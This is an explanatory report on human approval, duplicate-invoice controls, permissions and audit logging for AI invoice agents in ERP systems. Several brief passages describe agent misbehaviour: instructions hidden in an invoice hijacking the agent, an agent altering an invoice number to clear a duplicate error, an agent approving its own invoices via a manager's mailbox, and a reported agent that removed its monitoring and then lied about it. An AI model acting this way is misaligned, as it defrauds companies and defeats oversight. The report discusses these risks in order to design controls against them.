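A match doesn't by itself stop a payment. The paying agency has to work out whether the match is correct and whether the payment is improper, because two people can share a name and the government can owe money to a dead person's estate. But even a correct match won't prevent an improper payment if the agency doesn't act on it.

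Agencies can use the service before making an award, before paying or after paying, but a match found after payment can only help them recover the money. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 requires agencies to check relevant databases before they release federal funds. An executive order of March 2025, *Protecting America's Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, also directed the Treasury to do more checking before it sends agencies' payments. Earlier checks prevent late flags, but somebody still has to decide what to do about each match.

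### Microsoft's Payables Agent

Microsoft's agent works inside Business Central, the Microsoft ERP system for small and medium-sized companies. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent drafts invoices but never posts them without explicit human approval. Microsoft classes two of the agent's actions as high-risk and requires a person to approve them: creating a supplier and converting a draft into a purchase invoice.

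Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices emailed by suppliers or forwarded by employees. Microsoft recommends keeping the mailbox internal and not giving suppliers its address, so that employees see each invoice first and can spot possible fraud. The agent imports the PDF, extracts the text and looks for the supplier by registration number, by similar name and address, or with an AI search of the supplier list and past transactions. It then suggests the invoice lines and the accounts to charge.

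A company can also require someone to review each email before the agent drafts anything. In Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent*, this is a checkbox called "Review email", and the FAQ mentions skipping the step for faster processing. Skipping it matters most if suppliers write directly to the monitored mailbox, because the first person to look at a suspicious message may then be whoever reviews the finished draft. That reviewer sees the bill as a set of fields and would have to go back to the email to see that it came from an odd address.

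#### Creating a supplier

If the agent can't identify the supplier, it stops and asks a reviewer, whom Microsoft calls an agent supervisor. The reviewer can find the supplier's record or tell the agent to create a new one using details from the PDF. The agent blocks the new record, which prevents invoice processing until someone unblocks it.

The block exists because companies usually check a new supplier and its bank account by phoning the supplier's finance department, which the agent doesn't do. A reviewer who calls shouldn't use the phone number on the invoice, since a thief could answer.

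The strength of this gate depends on who can lift the block. Microsoft tells reviewers to unblock the supplier if they want the agent to continue with the current invoice right away. A reviewer with enough permissions could therefore request a supplier, unblock it and approve its first invoice in one sitting, and all three recorded human decisions would come from the same person. Giving someone else the permission to unblock suppliers would fix this.

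#### Approving the draft

The reviewer then checks the draft. Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities* explains that each field the agent changed has an icon, white for standard confidence and orange for low confidence, with a short reason such as "based on vendor history". The reviewer can edit the values and select "Done", which marks the review as complete and records the reviewer's name and the date. Microsoft suggests "Dismiss" for someone who wants to review the document later, but this hides the review bar and clears the markers, so the document looks much like one that has already been checked.

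Microsoft's two descriptions of this approval step aren't fully consistent. According to the FAQ, every conversion requires approval. According to the overview, a reviewer "can" check the suggested details, depending on the settings and the agent's confidence level, and Microsoft intends to make some steps optional that the public preview required. Perhaps a person must always confirm the conversion but doesn't always have to check the individual fields. A company that relies on this step should test whether the agent stops for approval on a clear, ordinary invoice.

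Once a reviewer finalises the draft, it becomes an unposted purchase invoice. Posting and payment happen outside the agent, under whatever approval rules the company itself has set up in Business Central.

#### Does it flag duplicates?

According to Microsoft's FAQ, the company tested its invoice agent on hundreds of scenarios, comparing it with human reviewers on reading the data, matching suppliers and suggesting accounts. The FAQ doesn't describe any duplicate detection.

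The overview also lists anomaly detection, approval flows and purchase order matching as unsupported. In its *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, Microsoft had said that the agent would eventually help with all three. Invoice Data Extraction's *Business Central Payables Agent Guide* reports that the agent now proposes purchase order matches but still lacks anomaly detection and approval flows. The guide's publisher sells a competing tool, so it has a reason to emphasize the gaps, but it agrees with Microsoft on these points.

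Microsoft's *Using AI Agents to build an agent to monitor invoices* demonstrates an agent that a customer could build with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. The example agent flags duplicates and recommends whether to approve, dispute or escalate, but the demonstration doesn't describe what the Payables Agent does.

Any duplicate check would therefore have to come from Business Central itself, and sources conflict on whether it has one. In its instructions for entering external document numbers, which include the supplier's invoice number, Microsoft says Business Central doesn't check them for duplicates. Fenwick, a firm that works with Business Central, says the standard system does check that a supplier's invoice number is unique, but only at posting. Fenwick also describes a change that moves the check to when someone enters the number. NORRIQ, another such firm, has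 an add-on that also checks at entry and shows an error if the number is already on another invoice from that supplier.

Microsoft's note is probably about entering the number, and a separate check probably runs at posting. If so, the person approving the agent's draft sees no duplicate warning, because the system hasn't compared the numbers yet. A second copy could pass that review and any later approval, and only produce an error when someone tries to post it.

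Business Central has another duplicate check for electronic documents. According to Microsoft, when a company imports a batch, the system won't create new entries for documents with the same supplier, external document number and date. This probably doesn't help with emailed PDFs, since the agent creates an entry for each PDF before extracting the supplier or the number.

None of these checks would catch the Acme pair, because 1042 and INV-1042 are different invoice numbers. An exact repeat of 1042 should trigger the posting check if both invoices are under the same supplier.

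Microsoft says the agent can try to fix validation errors by reading the error message and adjusting what it entered. This would help if a date were in the wrong format. But if a company adds a check at entry that rejects invoice 1042 because it already exists, changing the number would clear the error and create the duplicate. There is no evidence that the agent does this, but it is worth testing, which a company could do by sending the agent the same bill twice.

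### Agents from Oracle, SAP and Workday

Oracle's agent does more on its own than Microsoft's. Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control* describes "near-touchless processing", in which the agent reads a bill, fills in missing details and creates the invoice. Invoices without anomalies then continue through validation (Oracle's check that an invoice is complete and correct) and on towards payment. If the agent detects an anomaly, processing stops until a user cancels the invoice, corrects it or overrides the flag.

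So the Oracle agent itself requires a person's approval only for invoices that it flags. A company can still require approval for the others through its ordinary rules. If it doesn't, a duplicate that the agent misses may reach the payment run without anyone looking at it.

Invoice Data Extraction's *Oracle Fusion Duplicate Invoice Check* describes three duplicate controls in Oracle Fusion, the ERP system in which this agent works:

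- The standard check is always on. It refuses an invoice if the same supplier has already used its number in the same business unit, so the second invoice never exists.
- An optional check ignores the number and compares supplier, invoice type, amount, currency and date. A match puts the invoice on hold.
- Since Release 26C, the Payables Agent has had a duplicate pattern that a company can describe in ordinary language, including which fields to compare and how far back to look.

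The Acme pair would pass the first check because the numbers differ and the second because the dates differ. The agent's pattern could catch the pair if the company set it to compare only supplier and amount over the past month, but this would also produce more false flags. The pattern is off until the company enables it, so a company could adopt the agent for its speed and never turn on the intended safeguard.

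*Resolving Match Exceptions in Oracle Fusion*, from the Oracle users' group OATUG, explains that one invoice can have several holds and that the company can't pay it until all of them are gone. One optional setting, however, rechecks a duplicate hold during validation and releases it automatically if the invoices no longer match. This saves work when someone corrects a mistyped date. Presumably, changing the date on a real duplicate would also clear the hold without anyone formally deciding to release it.

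A hold does not always stop a payment, either. Oracle has a support article titled *Invoice Can Still Be Paid Manually when 'Hold All Invoices' is Enabled*. A company should try to pay a held invoice by each route it uses, including manual payment, before treating a hold as a complete block.

The agent can also create duplicates. On the discussion board for Oracle's *Payables Agent*, a customer reported that the agent created duplicate invoices when someone trained it on an invoice that was already in the system. This is only one report, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

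Oracle has a separate payments agent that helps users schedule payment runs, compare discounts for paying early and follow up failed payments, according to Oracle's *Payments Agent for Payment Options, Offers, and Execution*. A user must always review and confirm the agent's recommendations, offers and schedules before any action, and the company's existing approvals and segregation of duties still apply. However, a person who confirms a schedule is deciding about a whole set of payments, not checking each invoice again.

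SAP advertises more independence. It says its Invoicing Assistant will "eliminate or minimize human intervention" in processing invoices and scheduling payments, and will detect fraud. Within its Accounts Payable Assistant, SAP also lists an agent that handles payment requests from documents and emails, "initiating payments" and reporting their status. "Initiating" could mean that the agent sends money, or only that it creates a request for someone to approve. These are marketing descriptions, so a buyer would need to find out which meaning applies before giving the agent access to a mailbox that outsiders can write to.

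Financial Test Suite, from the finance software maker Workday, looks for anomalies such as duplicate invoices. Workday told CFO Dive that "the agent takes action to stop that duplicate payment". A limited set of customers was using it at the time, and general release was expected in the second half of 2026. Stopping a payment is easier to undo than making one, so there is a better case for letting software do it alone. The customer still needs someone to examine the stopped invoice, because a false flag could leave a real debt unpaid.

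| Product | Can it approve or pay without a person? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: Payables Agent | No. A person approves new suppliers and drafts, and posting is a separate step |
| Oracle: Payables Agent | It can move unflagged invoices towards payment, subject to the company's other approval rules |
| Oracle: Payments Agent | No. A user confirms each action |
| SAP: Accounts Payable Assistant | It can initiate a payment, but whether that sends money is unclear |
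| Workday: Financial Test Suite | Its described role is to stop a duplicate payment, not to make one |

### How permissions enforce a gate

An agent instructed never to pay without approval might still do so, because a language model can misread the instruction or follow a conflicting one hidden in an invoice. Microsoft says it tested its agent against malicious invoice content, which suggests it takes this possibility seriously.

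Permissions are a stronger barrier because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. When an agent tries to post an invoice, the ERP system checks whether the agent's account has the right to post, and blocks the posting if it doesn't.

Microsoft gives the Payables Agent its own user account in Business Central, so people can tell its work from employees' work in the records. By default, the account can access only the data, pages and actions needed to process supplier invoices. Administrators can't edit this default permission set, but they can copy it, change the copy and give the agent additional sets. A company that adds permissions to get around an inconvenience may weaken an approval requirement without noticing.

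The agent has its own identity, but its email monitoring runs in the background under the account of the user who activated it and depends on that user's access to the mailbox. Someone reviewing what the agent can do therefore needs to look at both accounts.

Segregation of duties should also cover the agent's settings. Microsoft separates users who can configure the agent from those who can only work on its tasks. Oracle has one privilege for managing the anomaly controls and another for clearing the flags they produce. An employee with both privileges could narrow the duplicate pattern so that it misses certain bills, and override any flags that still appear.

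#### One account with access to everything

Suppose a company lets an agent use one account to access its email, ERP system and bank. A thief emails a $4,000 bill from "The Acme Seals Co." that lists a new bank account. The agent finds no supplier by that name, so it creates one. It then enters the bill, posts it, and instructs the bank to pay.

With segregation of duties, at least two people would have handled that bill, and either might have asked why Acme had a new name and a new bank account. Here each step relies on the agent's first mistake, and the ERP system doesn't block any of them because the account has permission for them all. Even without fraud, if the agent mistakes a second copy of a bill for a new one, the account that made the error also approves the payment. Anyone who steals the account's credentials would have the same permissions.

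Giving an agent direct access to the bank is especially risky because the ERP system's holds apply only to payments made through that system. If the agent can enter a transfer on the bank's website, it can pay an invoice that is still on hold, and the bank would see a valid instruction from an authorised user.

It is safer to give the agent that reads email an account that can create drafts but can't change supplier records, post invoices or make payments. One person then posts the invoice, another releases the payment run, and the bank requires its own approval from a user whose login no agent has. A second agent with its own account could prepare the payments. This limits what either account can do alone, but it adds little checking if the second agent prepares payment for whatever the first has marked as ready.

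The agent must also have no access to the approver's account. Some companies let managers approve an invoice by replying to an email. If the agent can send messages from a manager's mailbox, it can approve its own invoices, and the ERP system will record the manager as the approver.

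## What should the audit log record?

An audit log is the time-stamped record of what the agent, the system and each person did to an invoice. It takes a good log to uncover an approval that an agent sent from a manager's mailbox. A reader who wasn't there should be able to work out from the log why the software flagged the invoice, what the reviewer saw, and why the reviewer paid or refused it.

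### One flag, from arrival to decision

Here is an invented log for the second copy of Acme's bill. At this company, an agent reads the invoices, and a fixed rule in the ERP system flags them.

| Time, 9 March | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Mail system | Received an email with one PDF and stored the original |
| 09:02:40 | AP-AGENT-1 | Read the PDF as Acme Seals, INV-1042, 5 March, $4,000 (model version 3, instructions version 12) |
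| 09:02:43 | ERP system | Duplicate rule, version 7: compared with Acme Seals, 1042, 3 March, $4,000. Score 0.91. Flagged and held |
| 09:02:50 | AP-AGENT-1 | Stated reason: "Same 100 seals as invoice 1042, and only one delivery on record" |
| 14:15:06 | J. Ortiz | Opened the flag. Screen showed both sets of fields, the score and the stated reason |
| 14:15:31 | J. Ortiz | Opened both PDFs |
| 14:17:20 | J. Ortiz | Opened the goods receipt |
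| 14:24:48 | J. Ortiz | Decision: duplicate, refused. Reason: "Acme's billing office confirmed by phone that it sent the bill twice" |

The company keeps the original PDF because, if the agent misread the amount, the fields it extracted wouldn't reveal the mistake. The log also stores the earlier invoice's details as they stood that morning. A link to invoice 1042 wouldn't be enough, because someone might correct its date a week later, and the flag would then make no sense.

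Version numbers matter because companies adjust their rules and vendors replace their models, so an auditor who runs today's rule on March's invoices may get different flags. Microsoft's Business Central records part of this in its telemetry, the technical data that the software can send to a monitoring service. When someone changes an agent's configuration, the telemetry records the user, the old and new AI models, and only a hash of the agent's instructions, which is a fixed-length code calculated from the text. A different hash shows that the instructions changed but not their earlier wording, so the company also needs the old text. Microsoft's toolkit for building agents keeps earlier versions of the instructions.

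The same toolkit includes a more detailed task log, which Microsoft describes in preview documentation as a troubleshooting tool. For each decision, the log shows which fields and values the agent could see on the page, which tools it could have used, and what data it had memorised. It also separates the agent's decisions from events such as a message arriving or a user stepping in. An investigator could use such a log to check whether the agent had looked at the delivery records before it wrote "only one delivery on record". But the log describes the agent's view of the page, which may differ from what the reviewer saw.

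The log should therefore record the agent's stated reason separately from the rule and the score. In the example, the rule raised the flag and the agent explained it afterwards. Even when the model raises the flag itself, its explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the flag.

The log should also record checks that find nothing. Some invoices enter SAP's software through routes that have no duplicate check, and if the log contains only flags, a reviewer can't tell those invoices from ones that passed.

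### Why the agent needs its own identity

If the agent had used Ortiz's account, the log would show that Ortiz both entered and refused the bill, and nobody could tell from it whether a person had been involved.

In a compliance brief on Joule Agents, the AI agents in its business software, SAP (2026) says that every agent has a unique identity and that the log shows which agent acted, what permissions it had at the time, what it did and on whose behalf. The log also includes blocked actions. These are worth keeping because an agent that tries to post an invoice forty times without permission has a problem even if no invoice goes through. The brief doesn't describe any record of what a human reviewer looked at.

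An identity also has to stay unique over time. The City of College Station's *Audit of Segregation of Duties within ERP Role-Based Access* (2024) found that the Texas city could give a departed employee's user ID to someone new after 12 weeks, so the same ID in the log could refer to two people. Departed employees also kept their access for an average of 32 days, so an entry under a former employee's name might record work they did before leaving or someone's use of an account that should have been closed. The audit covers the whole ERP system, not only accounts payable. A company would create the same confusion if it retired one invoice agent and gave its account to the next.

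### Why the ERP system should write the log

An agent's own report of its actions isn't enough, because agents can misreport what they did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a monitoring tool and then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The ERP system is a more reliable source for what happened inside it, since it carries out each change and can log it without relying on the agent. The agent's user account should have no permission to edit the log or switch it off.

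The ERP system can't record actions taken outside it. If the agent sends an email or enters a transfer on the bank's website, the evidence is in the mail system's log or the bank's.

Some ERP systems also log less than their owners want. The City of Olathe's *Accounts Payable Internal Controls* (2021), an audit in Kansas, found that when someone overrode an approval, the city's system required a second person to sign off but kept no audit trail of the override, so nobody could later check whether it was legitimate. Management replied that it had tried and failed to get reports of overrides from the system, which was more than 15 years old.

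Newer software may be able to log changes but leave much of the setup to the customer. In Business Central, a company has to activate the change log and choose which tables and fields it covers. If nobody selects the bank account field, the log won't show who changed Acme's bank account, even if it is running. Microsoft's *Auditing changes in Business Central* advises against tracking every field, or adding ledger entries and posted documents, because logging slows the system and enlarges the database. The log is also off during upgrades to a new version. Business Central can email a chosen person whenever a sensitive field such as a bank account number changes, which seems well worth setting up for supplier records.

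Since April 2023, Indian law has required companies that keep their books in accounting software to use software that logs every change and doesn't allow anyone to disable the log. Auditors must report whether the log worked all year. *Manner of Books of Account to be Kept in Electronic Mode*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, gives the text of the rule.

KPMG's *Trends in audit trail reporting* (2025) looked at 93 of India's largest listed companies and found that auditors had reported audit-trail exceptions at 55 of them for the year to March 2025. At 32 companies the software didn't log changes by privileged users, such as system administrators, and at 31 it didn't log changes made directly in the database. *Audit Trail*, a March 2026 article in the ICAI's journal, explains that direct database changes may never appear in the accounting program's own log.

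These gaps in what the software records don't show that anyone tampered with the books. KPMG found no exceptions that were purely about tampering, and the auditors of all 55 companies still reported no material weakness in their financial controls. But the people whose changes most often went unlogged are also best placed to rewrite a record. The figures cover accounting software generally, not invoices or agents specifically.

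### How to tell if someone has changed the log

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. If Ortiz later realises that the second bill was valid, the correction goes in as a ninth entry and the original decision stays in the log.

This works as long as nobody can get around the storage software. An administrator with full control of the machine might be able to, and a hash chain helps to reveal it. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and finding a second text with the same code is practically impossible. In a chain, the system calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

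hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

Suppose an administrator wants to protect a colleague who approved a bad invoice, and lowers the score in the third entry from 0.91 to 0.31. The third hash no longer matches its entry. The administrator can recalculate it, but the fourth hash depends on the third, so they would also have to recalculate the fourth and every hash after it.

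With enough access, the administrator could recalculate all the hashes and make the chain look valid. The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly somewhere the administrator can't reach, such as its outside auditor. If the auditor received the hash of the last entry on the evening of 9 March, any later change to that day's entries would produce a hash that doesn't match the auditor's copy. An administrator who changed the score that afternoon, before the hash went out, would escape detection. Sending a hash every few minutes would leave less time for such a change.

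A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. The hashes will still match if the software never recorded an action or the reviewer invented a phone call.

### How long products keep the evidence

Microsoft's Payables Agent produces a timeline of every step it took, from receiving the email to creating the draft. Microsoft stores the AI model's prompts and responses for only 20 days, to help with support requests. It gives no fixed retention period for the timeline, and administrators can delete old tasks.

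The table compares this with other retention periods. The periods for Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, come from Microsoft, and those for SAP's cloud platform come from the trade publication SAPinsider. The periods for accounting records come from the British government's guide *Running a limited company*, the German e-invoicing page *Retention period for e-invoices in years* and, for India, *Audit Trail*.

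| Record | Usual or minimum retention |
|---|---|
| Payables Agent: prompts and responses | 20 days |
| SAP cloud platform: events from running programs | 31 days |
| SAP cloud platform: audit log of sign-ins, permissions and settings | 90 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: audit log | 180 days |
| UK: company accounting records | 6 years from the end of the financial year |
| Germany: invoices | 8 years |
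| India: audit trail of the accounts | 8 years |

Only the first row of the table covers an invoice agent. The SAP logs record activity on the platform underneath the business software, and Copilot is a separate product. Still, every software default retention period in the table is much shorter than the time a company must keep the invoice.

Companies can pay to keep some records longer. Purview, Microsoft's service for searching audit records, keeps them for up to a year in its premium version and up to ten years with an additional licence. This may not help with invoices, because Microsoft says Business Central sends Purview only the events that need administrator privileges, which presumably excludes ordinary approvals. *Control 1.7*, an individual's guide to Microsoft's logging, adds that records created by non-human accounts expire after a fixed period of one year. If that's right,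 a company could pay for ten years of storage and still lose its agents' entries after one. The guide is a secondhand source, so a company should check this with Microsoft.

The forum post *AI Agent Audit Report* (2026) describes two reports for Oracle's agents. The first lists each question and the agent's response, and the second lists every step the agent took. The second has a date filter because it can return so many results, but the post doesn't specify how far back either report goes.

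Twenty days is too short for most cases in which someone would want the evidence. Some of Richmond's small duplicates went unnoticed until auditors found them long after payment. If the same thing happened with the Payables Agent, the company would still have the invoice, the approver's name and perhaps the timeline, but not the text of the model's input and output.

The simplest solution is to copy the important parts into the invoice's permanent record when the reviewer makes a decision. For the Acme flag, these are the eight entries above and the documents they refer to, which take up little space. Keeping every prompt for eight years would cost more, and Microsoft notes that prompts can contain personal data, which is a reason not to keep them longer than necessary.

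### A click is not a check

Microsoft tells Business Central reviewers to review all the agent's suggestions before they select "Done", but doesn't describe anything that stops them from selecting it immediately. Selecting it also clears the confidence markers from the fields, so someone who opens the invoice later may not see which values the agent was unsure about and would have to check the task's history, if it still exists.

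An approval entry proves only that someone using a particular account clicked a button. Ortiz's entry would look the same if a colleague had borrowed the computer or if Ortiz had refused the bill without reading it.

The rest of the Acme log gives better evidence. Ortiz opened both bills and the goods receipt, which is at least consistent with comparing them. The phone call is stronger evidence because someone else can confirm it with Acme, especially if the note names the person who answered. But a missing entry doesn't prove that nobody checked. A reviewer who counts the boxes in the warehouse has done a better check than one who opens a PDF, but the log won't show it unless they write it down.

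### What a log can measure

With enough entries, a company can also look for patterns in how its reviewers work. Four measures are easy to calculate, but all can be misleading.

**Time to decision** depends on when the clock starts. Ortiz refused the bill 5 hours and 22 minutes after the flag appeared, but only 9 minutes and 42 seconds after opening it. The first figure is mostly time spent waiting in the queue. The second is closer to the time spent reviewing, though it would also include any breaks. Very short times are more informative, since nobody can compare two unfamiliar invoices in three seconds. But three seconds may be enough for a reviewer who has seen the same monthly rent bill flagged ten times.

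**Documents opened** shows whether the reviewer had the evidence on screen, but not whether they read it. Some review screens display both invoices side by side, so a careful reviewer may have nothing to open. If reviewers learn that their manager counts opened documents, some will open and close every file without reading it.

Bulk approvals, which came up in an audit of Deschutes County, Oregon, are visible in the log only if every item in a batch has a shared identifier. Otherwise, 60 approvals made in one action may appear as 60 separate decisions with the same time. Approving in bulk can be reasonable when one known cause, such as a new invoice format, has produced dozens of identical false flags. A lack of bulk approvals also doesn't show that a reviewer was careful, because they could have clicked through 60 invoices one at a time in two minutes.

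**Share of flags rejected** is the percentage of flagged invoices that the reviewer decides are valid. The right percentage depends on the software's precision, so a figure near 0% or 100% doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer is just clicking the same button. If only 2% of flags are correct, a perfect reviewer rejects 98% of them.

An intermediate rejection rate can be just as misleading. Suppose the software flags 100 invoices, of which 20 are real duplicates. A careful reviewer rejects the 80 false flags and stops all 20 duplicates. Another reviewer rejects 80 flags at random without looking at the invoices. Both reject 80% of the flags, but the second reviewer, on average, lets 16 duplicates through and refuses 16 valid invoices.

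To tell those two apart, the company has to know which of their decisions were right. It can have a second person recheck a random sample without seeing the first decision, or it can check the log to see who approved the invoice whenever a supplier or auditor finds a duplicate payment. The second method takes almost no extra work, but it finds only the mistakes that someone else notices.

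## What do auditors and the law require of the human approval?

No general rule in US or EU law requires a person to approve a supplier's invoice, but companies listed in the US must have financial controls that work. If one of those controls is a person checking flagged invoices, the company, and often its auditor, needs evidence that the checking happens. European data-protection law can require a human decision, but mainly when the supplier is an individual and the company refuses to pay.

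The US audit standards cover all financial controls and don't mention duplicate flags, so applying them to a reviewer such as Ortiz takes some interpretation.

### Internal control over financial reporting

Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures that gives a company reasonable assurance that its published accounts are right. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of US-listed companies. Under its standard *AS 2201*, these procedures are meant to keep the records accurate, ensure that the company records transactions properly and spends money only as management has authorised, and prevent or promptly detect unauthorised uses of assets that could have a material effect on the accounts. Material roughly means large enough to matter to an investor.

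If Ortiz lets the second Acme bill through, the books show $8,000 of seals when the company bought $4,000. One error of that size wouldn't concern the auditor of a large company. The serious finding is a material weakness, which is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or catch a material error in time. Because this depends on what could go wrong, a company can have a material weakness in a year with no duplicate payments, or pass despite losing small sums to duplicates every month.

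The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which first required US public companies to keep accounting controls, accepts management's "general or specific authorization". Under that wording, management can approve a rule, such as paying every invoice that passes the three-way match, without approving each invoice.

### What section 404 adds

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, requires management to assess the company's controls every year and report whether they are effective. At larger companies, an independent auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

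A company generally needs an auditor's opinion on its controls once outside investors hold shares worth $75 million or more, though many newly listed companies are exempt. The SEC (2020), the US securities regulator, adopted a rule that also exempts some low-revenue companies, but they must still assess their own controls. Grant Thornton's *SEC expands ICFR independent audit exemption* gives the revenue limit as $100 million.

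The SEC may soon exempt many more companies from the auditor's opinion. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal published in May, would require the opinion only for companies that have filed reports for at least five years and whose publicly held shares have been worth $2 billion or more for two years running. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports the SEC's estimate that this would newly exempt 26.7% of registered companies. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal in its current form, partly because about 81% of domestic companies would have no auditor's opinion by default.

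Management at the exempt companies would still have to assess its controls, but nobody outside the company would routinely test whether a reviewer like Ortiz does the job.

### How an auditor tests a person's review

An auditor tests a control's design and its operation separately. The design is sound if the control would catch material errors when competent people carry it out as written. The control operates effectively if competent people do carry it out as written. The PCAOB standard ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. Asking is never enough by itself, so an auditor needs more than Ortiz's assurance that "I always compare both bills."

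The PCAOB's staff guidance *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013) explains how to test reviews by managers. It says that confirming a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control works. The guidance doesn't create new rules and is written for broader reviews, such as a monthly comparison of expenses with a budget, but its questions also apply well to a person reviewing duplicate flags.

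**Competence and authority.** Ortiz needs to understand purchase orders and goods receipts well enough to tell an invoice for a second delivery from a repeat invoice for the same delivery. Ortiz also needs the authority to refuse approval. If the purchasing manager can overrule every refusal with a phone call, the control has a weakness even if Ortiz reviews each invoice carefully.

In a budget review, any difference above $50,000 might trigger an investigation. In invoice review, the trigger is the software's flag, so the software's settings determine what Ortiz sees. If the company excludes invoices under $5,000 from the duplicate check, the Acme pair never reaches Ortiz, and neither does anything else that small. With 20,000 such invoices a year averaging $2,000, $40 million goes unscreened. An auditor would want to know who chose the limit and whether another control covers the invoices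 below it.

To auditors, the **precision** of a review means whether it is fine-grained enough to catch a material error, not the share of flags that are correct. A review that depended on software with low recall would be imprecise in this sense, even if the software produced few false flags. According to the PCAOB staff, a review of detailed items is generally more precise than a review of totals, and a regular review is more precise than an occasional one. So comparing two bills should be more precise than scanning the total of a payment run. A procedure that only explains differences is also less precise than one meant to prevent or detect errors. That is a problem if Ortiz's real task is to type a reason beside each flag to clear the queue.

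**The reliability of the information.** Ortiz sees fields that an agent extracted, a score and a written explanation. If the agent read $4,000 as $40,000, Ortiz may be carefully comparing the wrong numbers. The auditor therefore also has to test the controls over the accuracy and completeness of that data. Ortiz can't learn anything from a queue of flags about invoices that entered through an interface with no duplicate check. The staff guidance criticises audit firms that tested a review but not the logic of the query that generated the report the reviewer used.

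The supplier's PDF also needs some scrutiny, since a fraudster or an employee could have edited it. Amendments published in the Federal Register (2024) set out how auditors must evaluate electronic information that the company receives from outside and passes on to them, which would include an emailed invoice. The PCAOB (2025) later published worked examples.

The auditor looks for evidence of the steps the reviewer took, the conclusion, and any correction that followed. In Celonis's software, marking a bill as a duplicate doesn't cancel it, so the control would fail if the reviewer correctly marked a duplicate but the company still paid it. The reviewer also needs to record a reason for dismissing a flag, such as the receipt number of the second delivery.

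#### Why a bare stamp falls short

If the log contains only "Approved, J. Ortiz, 14:24", the auditor can look up Ortiz's training and approval limit but has no record of the review itself.

The auditor can repeat the comparison for a sample of flags to see whether the decisions were right. This helps, but if 90 of 100 flags are false, someone who approves all 100 invoices unread is still right about 90 of them. Only the ten real duplicates would expose the lack of review, and a small sample may contain just one or two.

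Under the PCAOB standard, auditors can't infer that a control works from the absence of errors, because there may have been nothing to catch. A year without known duplicate payments therefore doesn't show that the human approval works. The standard also allows a control to be effective without working perfectly every time, so one missed duplicate doesn't necessarily make the approval ineffective.

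Auditors don't always do this testing well. In their 2010 inspections, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46 of 309 audits (15%), the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. That figure is old and covers all kinds of controls, so we can't use it to estimate how often auditors accept a bare stamp on an invoice today.

### When software is the control

A company can also rely on the software itself. The PCAOB standard generally treats an automated control as lower risk than one that depends on a person, if the company controls who can change the program. An auditor who has tested a fully automated control can sometimes rely on that result in later years after confirming that nothing has changed.

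This approach works well for an exact-match rule. The auditor enters invoice 1042 twice, confirms that the system rejects the second copy, and next year checks that the rule and its settings, including any switch on the supplier's record, have not changed.

A language-model agent is much less suited to it. The agent may treat two similar invoices differently, and its vendor may replace the model mid-year. An auditor would probably need a larger sample, and a new one after each significant change. The standard dates from 2007 and doesn't cover such systems, so this is an inference from its reasoning about stable programs.

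If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the auditor may use a report by the vendor's own auditor. The report has to include tests of the vendor's controls, because a description alone isn't evidence that they work. The vendor may also assume in the report that customers have certain controls of their own. If these include reviewing every flag, the auditor has to check that this customer does so.

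### Guidance on generative AI

The most specific guidance is *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026) from COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and audit associations. US companies widely use COSO's control framework for their section 404 assessments. The guidance isn't law, and its examples are illustrations rather than measured results, but management and auditors can now base their arguments on the same text.

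Its central question for a reviewer is whether management relies on the AI's output as part of the evidence that a control works. In COSO's example of reliance, AI matches accounting entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves them using only the AI's output. Management isn't relying on that output if the manager repeats the match for all the items or a sample and documents it.

If Ortiz refused the Acme bill because of the agent's note that only one delivery was on record, that would be relying on the agent. Opening both bills and the goods receipt would avoid this, at least for this flag. But even someone who reviews flags carefully relies on the software for every invoice it doesn't flag, and COSO's example doesn't address that.

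When a company relies on the AI, COSO expects it to document the prompt, configuration and model version, justify how it samples, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. The company may need to copy prompts before the vendor deletes them.

COSO doesn't ask for a person at every step. It wants human checking in proportion to the risk, and lists it alongside four other approaches:

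- testing the AI on prepared cases
- comparing its output with that of other models or fixed rules
- monitoring its results for unusual changes
- having an outsider validate it

One of its examples is an agent that posts reconciliations automatically when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and a sample is checked afterward.

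COSO extends segregation of duties to the AI's settings, so the people who configure the AI shouldn't approve its output. It also warns of alert fatigue, in which reviewers miss real problems because they get too many alerts, and recommends that rules for suppressing alerts expire. For example, if Acme's invoices produce false flags during a change of format, a three-month suppression is safer than one with no end date, which people may forget to remove.

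The PCAOB has been slower. Board member Christina Ho said the regulator had fallen behind on AI and called for guidance on audit firms' own use of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). By May 2026, commenters had sent dozens of letters pressing the PCAOB to act on AI and other risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The PCAOB's *All Academics Updates* lists no announcements on AI in companies' financial controls from mid-July to 10 November 2026. For now, auditors have to apply the general standard to invoice agents.

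### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight here?

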